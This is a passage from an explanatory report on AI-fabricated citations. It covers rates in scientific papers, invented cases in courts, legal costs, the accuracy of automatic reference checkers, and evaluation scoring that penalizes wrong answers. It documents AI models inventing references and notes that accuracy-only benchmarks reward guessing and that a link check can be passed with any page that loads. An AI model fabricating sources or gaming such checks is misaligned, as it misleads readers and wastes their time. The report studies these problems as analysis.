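Zhao and colleagues covered more fields, but that explains only part of the difference, because the two counts also differ for PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample list about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers at the end of 2025.

The first step of the *Lancet* audit probably accounts for much of this. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could find it only if the reference carried a wrong one, which the language model might have made up or a publisher's software might have added. The audit left out the 23% of references without an identifier. Most of those were websites, books and reports, but many invented papers would be among them too. If about 1.2% of these excluded references were invented, they alone would produce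 Zhao and colleagues' rate.

Their rate could also be too high. If authors began citing more sources that the databases don't cover, such as very new preprints, the method would count the increase as hallucination. The method also misses some fabricated citations, which lowers the rate. It accepts a real title with invented authors, and it accepts an invented title that several papers have already cited, because Google Scholar then shows consistent evidence of it.

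The *Lancet* count is therefore better used as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' count as a rough guide to scale. Both counts rose most steeply from mid-2024.

Smaller audits of computer science papers show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) flagged 20 papers with hallucinated references at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. Xu and colleagues, who ran the GHOSTCITE benchmark, also audited 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of them, with an 80.9% increase in 2025.

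The computing education audit *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspicious references by hand to confirm 30 hallucinated ones, in 14 papers. It used a strict definition, so some of the other 434 may also be fake. At the field's main US conference, the number of confirmed hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### The next readers

Readers can't avoid the problem by avoiding a few bad papers. Of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues also found invented references spread thinly over many papers. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones, but the rates in between showed no consistent pattern, so a journal's standing helps little outside those extremes.

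The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Doctors and clinical guideline writers use reviews so they don't have to read every study themselves. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references researchers could check were invented. Each fake reference fit the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

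Peer review removes few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

Checking whether a cited paper exists also gets harder as fake citations accumulate. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. A reader who searches for a fabricated title may find an entry for it and must then notice that it leads to no paper.

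### Requests for records that don't exist

Librarians get some of this work by email. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives that way. Some of these questions ask for published works or unique historical records that don't exist. The 15% also includes questions about real sources, so the share about invented ones must be smaller.

The library's staff find it harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist, because they have no journal contents page to check. The only copy of a letter may be in a box that the catalogue describes in one line, so the letter could exist even if a catalogue search finds nothing. It could also be in another archive.

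A librarian could spend an afternoon on one such request, but there seem to be no published logs of how long they take. The evidence from libraries is one estimate and some anecdotes. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions one of the anecdotes, about a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery didn't exist.

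### Fake cases in court

Courts leave better records because judges write decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers and most of the rest involved people representing themselves.

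The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November the fourth quarter had 117, on pace for about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, given how few cases there are.

The fall looks real, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May and has gained 879 since. Only about 700 of those seem to come from decisions made after mid-May, so Charlotin must still be finding older ones. The database also can't include citations to fake cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge commented.

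In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. By his provisional count, 64% involve people or companies without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Employment tribunals account for 24% of the incidents. Each side normally pays its own costs in these tribunals, so an employer will usually have to pay for the time its lawyers spend looking for an invented case.

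Prosecutors have cited invented cases too. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had decided to continue a case against a child, and the child's side challenged the decision in the High Court. A senior Crown prosecutor's written reasons referred three times to a 2024 precedent called *R v J*, which does not exist. The prosecutor called it an error and said the intended case was *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision by the House of Lords.

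The child's lawyers replied that the principles in the written reasons weren't in that case either, and two judges had to rule on the argument. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but held that it didn't affect the outcome, because the issue was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the court didn't explain how the citation got into the record, so AI may not have been responsible. In July, however, the CPS had admitted giving the High Court AI-generated cases in an extradition appeal.

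### What lawyers charge for the search

One invented case can take up several people's time. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, more than one of Versant's lawyers searched Westlaw and Lexis, two large legal databases, for a case the other side had cited. They found nothing and told the court, which also searched and found nothing. About two weeks later, the other side withdrew the citation.

The most useful record of hours comes from a Florida lawsuit against Tesla in which the plaintiff's motions cited hallucinated cases. Tesla's lawyers reported spending more than five hours and asked for $1,096, or less than $220 an hour. The plaintiff called the hours excessive, but the court awarded sanctions, according to internetcases' *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing*. The hours included reviewing the false citations, drafting a motion to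 strike the filings and responding to another motion, so they don't show how long the checking alone took.

Other bills are far larger:

- In one US case, three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge ordered one lawyer to pay $80,000 in attorney fees and about $15,000 in fines, the ABA Journal reports. After the other side pointed out the errors, that lawyer had removed the false information and refiled the argument, which the judge called an attempted cover-up.
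- In Puerto Rico, law firms asked for nearly $88,000 after two lawyers filed motions with many inaccurate or nonexistent citations. The judge reduced the amounts, according to the ABA Journal.
- In Alabama, the law firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in attorney fees over hallucinated cases. The judge reprimanded the attorney but didn't sanction the firm, as described in ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

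These are real payments and claims, so they are better evidence than anecdotes, but they don't give a price per citation. Dividing $80,000 by the 23 false cases and quotations gives almost $3,500 each, though much of that probably paid for legal argument about the fakes, which costs far more than finding them.

Fee awards also leave out a large part of the cost. A lawyer who checks 40 citations and finds them all sound can bill only the client for that work. In the charity's report, sound citations took up two-thirds of the checking time, and a court would rarely have reason to award compensation for that kind of time.

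Lawyers who don't check an opponent's citations may not recover their fees when the citations turn out to be fake. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award fees to the other side, who seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law blog, suggests that they might have received fees if they had spotted and reported the fakes. The ruling gives lawyers a financial reason to check an opponent's citations, but they have to do the work before they know whether anyone will pay for it.

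### Sending the cost back to authors

Courts and publishers are trying to make authors check their own citations. One US state now requires court filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Fines give lawyers a reason to check their citations. The Oregon Court of Appeals charges $500 to $1,000 per hallucinated citation. It fined one lawyer $10,000 for a brief with 15 hallucinated cases. The fine could have been $16,500, but the presiding judge noted the lawyer's serious health problems (ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*).

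At about $220 an hour, five minutes of a lawyer's time costs $18. A $500 fine makes a five-minute check worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that the citation is fake and somebody will notice. If opponents and judges rarely check, the fine has less effect.

People representing themselves have no professional license to lose, but courts can still penalize them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a 2023 Maine case in which the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's attorney fees.

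In science, an archive's moderators or a journal's editors are usually the first barrier to wrong citations. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't systematically check references, so they were probably rejecting the papers for other faults. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through.

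Taylor & Francis, a large academic publisher, told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with worrying references back to their authors. It usually rejects a paper if such references make up more than a small share of the list or seriously damage the paper's integrity. Returning a paper makes the author do the checking, but the publisher's staff must find the suspicious references first.

Editors disagree about what to do after publication. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who used to edit two major medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this would make authors check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and otherwise prefers a public correction. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the decision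 should depend on what the reference supports.

Bauchner and Rivara's rule would be simpler to apply, and authors would have more to fear from it. But it could remove sound findings over one incidental reference, and everyone who had cited those findings would then have to work out whether they still hold. Topaz's rule avoids that, but an editor has to read each paper closely enough to judge how much the fabricated reference matters. Either rule would be a big change, because when Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references.

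## How far automatic checkers reduce the work

Software can look up a whole reference list in minutes, but a person still has to deal with whatever it flags. Automatic tools are much worse at telling whether a source supports a claim than at looking up references. With current tools, the charity's analyst might save about an hour of the three and a half hours of checking.

### Four kinds of checker

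- *Link tests* request each web address and record whether a page opens.
- *Database lookups* search for the title or identifier in indexes such as Crossref and compare the details. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes an open-source example that searches several databases.
- *Judge models* read the reference and decide whether it is real, either from memory or with the help of searches.
- *Support checkers* fetch the source, look for the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

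Only support checkers attempt the support check. The other three automate parts of the existence check.

### What a flag is worth

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well software checks whether references exist. The benchmark has 2,526 BibTeX references, about 40% of which are sound. The rest have one of 14 types of error, from invented identifiers to titles that are one word off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need". The researchers made most of the bad references by altering real ones.

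Thirteen checkers were tested on 1,119 of the references. One looked up each DOI, and the other 12 were language models answering from memory. Each checker has a *detection rate*, the share of bad references it flags, and a *false-positive rate*, the share of sound ones it flags. False-positive rates ranged from 0.043 for the DOI lookup to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

More than half of the references in this test were bad, but real reference lists usually contain far fewer. The share of flags that are correct, called the checker's precision, depends on that base rate. Bayes' rule gives it as:

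precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate. The top line is the share of all references that are bad and flagged, and the bottom line adds those that are sound but flagged anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a detection rate of 0.476 and a false-positive rate of 0.050. At a base rate of 2%, its precision is:

(0.476 × 0.02) / (0.476 × 0.02 + 0.050 × 0.98) = 0.0095 / 0.0585 ≈ 16%

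Five out of six flags are therefore false alarms that a person must clear. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 references, 200 of them bad. The last column is based on the assumption that a person needs one minute to look up a sound reference and ten to investigate a bad one.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged | Precision | Time to clear the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
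| DOI lookup | 44 | 421 | 9% | 14 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% | 24 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 181 | 1,509 | 11% | 55 hours |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 4,028 | 4% | 95 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 3% | 145 hours |

Looking up all 10,000 references by hand would take 197 hours, so even a checker with low precision saves a lot of work. That saving has to be weighed against the bad references the checker misses. Gemini leaves only 585 references to look up but misses 105 of the 200 bad ones. DeepSeek catches one more bad reference than Opus, but looking up the references it flags takes 90 hours longer.

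The 2% rate is an assumption, and Kim, Brendel and Reizinger say published findings support only a rough estimate. If the rate were 0.27%, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, only one in 40 of Gemini's flags would be correct. If a model wrote a reference list from memory and invented half the entries, 90% of the flags would be correct. The same tool can therefore suit an author checking an AI-written draft but frustrate a journal screening ordinary submissions.

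HALLMARK therefore recommends that a conference with few bad references and little reviewer time prioritize a low false-positive rate when choosing a checker. A high detection rate matters more when many references are bad, or when missing one is far worse than having to clear a false alarm.

ICLR, a large AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions with an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations before review. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger say that ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate, but they give no figure. They note that each flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, and recommend treating it as a prompt for human review rather than a finding.

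### Rates that change outside the test

A checker's published false-positive rate may not hold for other references. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on two sets of references. The sound references in the first set came from clean bibliographic records. The references in the second came from manuscripts and public archives, and kept their inconsistent formatting and missing details.

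GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the clean set but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the real-world set. The rate rose from 17% to 47% for GPTZero's checker but fell from 94% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so there is no simple way to correct for the difference between the sets.

Shi and colleagues argue that the clean set simulates real errors well, because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both sets. But that comparison leaves out the sound references, where the checkers' results changed most.

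Their own system searches the web first and turns to scholarly sources only for references it can't confirm. In the real-world set, it caught 95% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 2% of references were bad, only 27% of the flagged ones would be bad. The same team built the system and the test, so the system may do less well on other references.

Commercial models can also change while keeping the same name. In HALLMARK, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of valid references in May 2026 and 15% in September, with the same prompt and references.

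### Why searching can add false alarms

In HALLMARK, giving models access to databases increased false alarms. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 0.411 to 0.478 when it could make up to five lookups per reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.127 to 0.431 with a lookup program. Both models also caught more bad references, but they tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

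Many of those flags are wrong because no single database covers everything, as Xu and colleagues found when they built the software for GHOSTCITE. arXiv, for example, has only the papers that their authors posted there. The HALLMARK team measured the effect by looking up the same references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and applying three different rules:

| Rule | Bad references caught | Sound references flagged |
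|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 42% | 20% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule misses most corrupted citations because their titles still match a real paper, so it catches few bad references. A better rule also flags a reference when its details conflict with a record. The team's own program, bibtex-updater, uses this rule and caught 82% of bad references while flagging 5% of sound ones.

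A lookup can also fail because the software misread the PDF. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier audit by the same author, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 AI survey papers led nowhere. None of the 939 citations behind that figure was fabricated. The software lost spaces when it extracted text from PDFs, so it looked up identifiers with the next word attached. Another 208 of the "citations" seem to have been fragments of tables and captions.

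For the new audit, İlter read 9,281 references from the papers' source files and looked them up again. The software verified 8,645 and left 326, about one in 28, for manual review. İlter found 13 fabrications among those 326.

This is good evidence that lookups can remove most of the work of an existence check, though with some gaps. The software set aside 261 web pages, datasets and similar sources without assessing them. Its first pass compared titles but not authors. Two of the 13 fabrications carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a reader who checked only the number would have accepted them. İlter recommends that checkers report "not found" separately from "not checked", so that a database outage doesn't count against an author.

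### Recent papers

Models that judge references from memory tend to flag valid papers published after their training data ends. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of valid references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of those from 2021 to 2023. Eight of the 12 models in HALLMARK flagged more than 59% of the newer references. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7% and Sonnet 4.6 only 12%, but their training data may have included the same records.

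Searching doesn't fully solve this, because databases can take weeks or months to list a new paper. Assistants are also least reliable when they cite recent papers.

Some models did better when reminded of their training cutoff and told to answer "uncertain" about papers they might not know. GPT-5.1 stopped wrongly flagging the recent papers it gave a verdict on, but it also answered "uncertain" for more than half of the older references, which a person would then have to check. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of recent references and 9% of older ones.

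### Checking in two stages

The best results in HALLMARK came from a two-stage design. Bibtex-updater first checks references against database records, then passes only the uncertain ones to a language model with search tools. In the main test, it classified 882 of the 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to the second stage. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99% of bad references and flagged 3.7% of sound ones.

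Most of the sound references never reach the model, so a model that flags too readily raises fewer false alarms. If 2% of references were bad, about one flag in three would be correct, compared with one in six for Gemini. On a second set of references, the false-positive rate was 5.8%, which would lower the share of correct flags to one in four.

Both figures are best read as upper limits, because the team developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and the program's checks partly match the errors in the test. The two-stage system's lead over simpler designs depends on what counts as an error. If flagging a real paper with wrong details counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone does better.

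### Links that open

Assistants can also run some checks before the reader sees the answer. Rao and colleagues turned their test for dead links into a short program called urlhealth. They gave it to three models answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad links as they wrote.

The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports these as 6- to 79-fold reductions. The smaller GPT-5 nano ran the tests but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead.

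The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the final answers contained a similar share of unclassified links, another 1% to 2% of their links would be dead.

Working links save the reader some searching, but the reader still has to check whether each source supports the claim, since many citations with working links failed Fact Check in the PwC test. The urlhealth experiment measured only whether links open, and a model can pass by replacing a dead link with any page that loads.

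### Reading the source against the claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding before verifying* that a sentence with a citation often contains several claims, and that the source may be cited for only one of them. Their system first rewrites the sentence to isolate the claim the source should support. It then selects up to ten sentences from the source and labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

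He and colleagues tried 18 models for the labelling step on 144 citations and scored each with macro F1, which weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.56 and the best was 0.69. Scores were about the same when people rewrote the sentences and picked the evidence, so the models often misjudge a passage even when it has been found for them. The system costs roughly 1.2 cents per citation, and they recommend it for deciding which citations an expert should look at first.

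*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks the citations in a whole manuscript. It extracts each cited claim, downloads the source, highlights the relevant passages and gives a verdict with an explanation. The median run took 11 minutes, and the median manuscript had 39 references, almost the same number as in the charity's report. The reviewer can do other work while the tool runs, but still has to read the results.

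Limited access to sources is a major problem for automatic checkers. In a separate test, Ref Verifier found the full text of 57.6% of references, including 86% of those in computer science and 35% of those in biomedicine. More than half of the missing sources had no free copy online. For some of these, the tool read only the free first pages and labelled the claim "not supported" instead of reporting that it couldn't get the paper.

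When the tool had the full paper, one of its top three passages was correct for 68% of claims. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time across eight manuscripts. In most disagreements, the tool chose "partially supported" and the annotator chose "supported", so its mistakes tended to create extra work. But few of the claims were actually unsupported, so the test is weak evidence of how many bad citations the tool would miss. The 11 reviewers who tried it found it useful but said they would re-check its "not supported" verdicts.

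### A legal checker and the claims it passes

In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) took more care to compare their tool's verdicts with human judgments. GANDR answers legal questions from supplied passages. A model writes the answer, then a second run of the same model checks each claim against its cited passage without seeing the first run's reasoning. The check almost never changes the answer, but it shows the reader which claims to look at.

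Two people with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. On the 131 where they agreed with each other, 80% of the tool's flags were correct, and it flagged 88% of the claims they questioned. The tool was much less reliable at naming the problem, and its exact label, such as "partially supported" or "miscited", matched theirs only 46% of the time.

The 88% is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four labels, so the tool had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. The published rates imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims and that the annotators questioned 11 of those 35.

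Suppose that in ordinary use GANDR passes 80 of every 100 claims and flags the other 20. At the same rates, about 25 of the passed claims and 16 of the flagged ones would be questionable, so it would catch only about 39% of the questionable claims. A sample of 35 is too small for a precise estimate, and the annotators were collaborators on the project. Even so, a reader has more reason to act on GANDR's flags than to rely on the claims it passes.

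### What is left for the analyst

Suppose a lookup tool confirms 36 of the 38 real sources in the charity's report, but flags the other two by mistake along with both fabricated ones. The analyst saves the minute it takes to find each of the 36 but still has to investigate the four flagged sources. The total time falls from 210 minutes to 174.

A support checker with Ref Verifier's success rates would get the full text of about 22 of the 38 real sources and point to the right passage in about 15. If each correct pointer halves the four minutes spent finding and reading the passage, the analyst saves another 30 minutes, which leaves 144 minutes. This estimate is generous because the analyst would lose time on the seven wrong pointers, and because many sources on drinking water are government reports, which scholarly databases often don't list.

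Of those 144 minutes, the analyst spends 122 finding and reading passages in real sources. The analyst could skip most of that work by accepting every "supported" verdict without checking the source, but any misattributed citation the tool had passed would then stay in the report.

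## Should evaluations weight errors by checking time?

An assistant can do better on an error count even if its mistakes take longer to check. Weighting each error by its checking time would correct this, but the right weights depend on who is checking and what kind of source they need. Evaluators would do best to publish error counts and checking times separately, and combine them only with weights they state.

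### One error, one point

Most of the error rates in earlier sections measure the share of citations that are invalid, hallucinated or unsupported. Each bad citation counts equally, whether a reader can reject it in two minutes or has to read a long report first.

Suppose two assistants each write a report with 100 citations. Assistant A invents eight web pages, and a reader needs two minutes to reject each one. Assistant B misattributes five claims to long documents, and each of these errors takes 15 minutes to reject. B makes fewer errors, but the reader spends 75 minutes rejecting them, compared with 16 minutes for A's.

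Now suppose A's eight inventions are archive records, like the ones that library users request after asking ChatGPT. If each takes 40 minutes to rule out, B is the better assistant by both measures:

| Assistant | Bad citations | Minutes to reject each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, inventing web pages | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| A, inventing archive records | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| B, misattributing citations | 5 | 15 | 75 |

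These times are illustrative. The two assistants require the same checking time when an invented citation takes about nine minutes to reject (75 divided by 8), so a reader choosing between them only needs to know whether rejecting one takes more or less time than that for the kinds of sources they use.

Evaluators can't avoid this choice by leaving errors unweighted. A plain count also has weights, and they are all equal.

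### Scores that penalize wrong answers

Some evaluations already score a wrong answer below no answer, though most don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam where a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is only 10% sure still gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so always guessing gives the best average score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

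*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

They propose giving each question a confidence target, *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

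*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the target.

| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but this is a misprint. The formula gives 3, and the 2026 paper uses 3.

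The question also states the penalty for a wrong answer, which earlier hallucination benchmarks mostly did not disclose. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers whenever it is at least 60% confident will answer too often for some evaluators and too rarely for others. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every setting, because it can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

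Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer watching accuracy would have rejected it. With stated penalties for errors, it raised every model's score at every setting. The test at zero penalty was slightly different, because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

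Without the double-checking, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a model that refused every question would have scored.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a fixed penalty of one point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to models that had no access to search or documents. The score is:

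100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions add nothing. According to the instructions, abstaining is better than being wrong, but the paper doesn't mention telling models how large the penalty is.

When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Models have since improved a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 with the easiest questions removed, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

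The size of the penalty decides which of these models leads. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions that it didn't get right. Together with its score, this implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Their scores at three penalties would be:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
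|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

The last row is hypothetical, since a model that knew about the higher penalty might have abstained more often.

AA-Omniscience doesn't test citations, and its penalty doesn't come from any measurement of what a wrong answer costs.

### From minutes to a penalty

An evaluation can base the penalty for a wrong citation on the time the reader loses. Suppose a reader would take 10 minutes to find a source for a claim without help. A correct citation takes 5 minutes to check, so it saves 5 minutes. A wrong one takes 15 minutes to reject, and the reader still has to do the 10-minute search, so the reader loses 15 minutes compared with having no citation.

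Let *s* be the minutes that a right citation saves and *c* the minutes that a wrong one costs. If the model has probability *p* of being right, giving the citation saves this many minutes on average:

*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *s*). Dividing by *s* makes a right citation worth one point, as in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, and a wrong one loses *c*/*s* points. With *s* = 5 and *c* = 15, a wrong citation loses 3 points, and the model should cite only when it is more than 75% confident.

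The same calculation gives very different penalties for other kinds of error, if a right citation always saves five minutes:

| What a wrong citation leads to | Minutes lost | Penalty | Cite only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader rejects an invented web page | 2 | 0.4 | 29% |
| The reader rejects a misattributed citation | 15 | 3 | 75% |
| The reader rules out an archive record | 40 | 8 | 89% |
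| The reader accepts it and loses ten hours | 600 | 120 | 99.2% |

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to *c* = 0, as if wrong citations took no time to reject. AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty would be right if a wrong citation wasted exactly as much time as a right one saved.

A model following the first row would give citations that are more likely to be wrong than right. This would save time for a reader who checks everything, but most readers don't, so an invented web page does more harm than two minutes of lost time.

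The table also shows that one penalty for all errors isn't enough. Assistant A has 92 sound citations and eight bad ones, while B has 95 sound and five bad, so B scores higher at any single penalty. A can score higher only if its errors carry a smaller penalty than B's. A confidence target discourages guessing, but it doesn't distinguish errors by how much time they waste.

A model can't predict which kind of error it might make, so it would have to use an average checking time, weighted by how often it makes each kind in that sort of task.

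### HALLMARK's effort tiers

HALLMARK, the benchmark for software that checks references, already gives different errors different weights. Kim and colleagues sort bad references into three tiers by how much effort a person needs to detect them:

- Tier 1 errors count once. One check is enough, as with an identifier that leads nowhere or an author called "John Doe".
- Tier 2 errors count twice. The person has to compare several details, as with a real title that has the wrong authors.
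- Tier 3 errors count three times. They include titles that are a word or two off and realistic references to papers that don't exist.

The weights apply to F1, a score that combines precision with recall (the share of bad references that a checker catches). A checker therefore gets more credit for catching errors that would take a person more effort. The weights are a ranking turned into numbers, and nobody timed people to see whether a tier 3 error takes three times as long as a tier 1 error.

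A false alarm always counts once, while the average bad reference in the main test counts about twice. The paper warns that a checker can therefore raise its weighted score by flagging too much. Its results contain a clear example:

| Checker | Sound references flagged | Ordinary F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 0.783 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 0.766 | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 0.727 | 0.821 |

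GPT-5.4 has the highest ordinary F1 of the three but the lowest weighted F1. The other two catch more bad references, but a person would have to clear many more false alarms, and effort weights should help reduce that kind of work.

Kim and colleagues also compared three tools (a DOI lookup, GPT-5.1 and their own bibtex-updater) under five sets of weights, from equal weights to 1, 4 and 9. The ranking was the same under all five. But because of a software error, the comparison measured only weighted recall, so false alarms did not affect it. They have fixed the error but recalculated the scores only for their own tool. They advise treating the result as evidence about recall, not about weighted F1.

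The three tools are also an easy case, because the DOI lookup caught only 22% of bad references and would have ranked last under any reasonable weights. But the choice of weights can change a ranking, as it did for GPT-5.4.

How an evaluation defines an error matters at least as much as whether it weights errors by checking time. In one study, treating flags on citations that gave wrong details for real papers as false accusations changed the rank of 16 of 20 tools and setups.

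### Review time in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses measured time instead of tiers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 220 tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare the results with work by human professionals. Software recorded the experts' review time, which averaged 109 minutes. The professionals estimated that doing a task from scratch took them 404 minutes on average.

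The researchers then estimated how long a task would take if a professional tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the work if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time a person needs to do the task and *w* the share of tasks where the expert preferred the model's work. For GPT-5, *w* was 39%, which gives:

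4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person, but only 1.12 times as fast with review and rework included. GPT-4o fell from 327 times as fast to 0.87 times, so using it took longer than doing the task by hand. The formula somewhat understates the models' speedup, because it counts acceptable work as a failure if the human version was better.

The same formula works for citations. In the charity's report, a full check takes 210 minutes and finds 12 bad citations. If the analyst needs ten minutes to find each replacement, the total is 330 minutes. Finding all 40 sources without the assistant would take 400 minutes, so the assistant makes the work about 1.2 times faster, ignoring the few minutes it takes to write the report.

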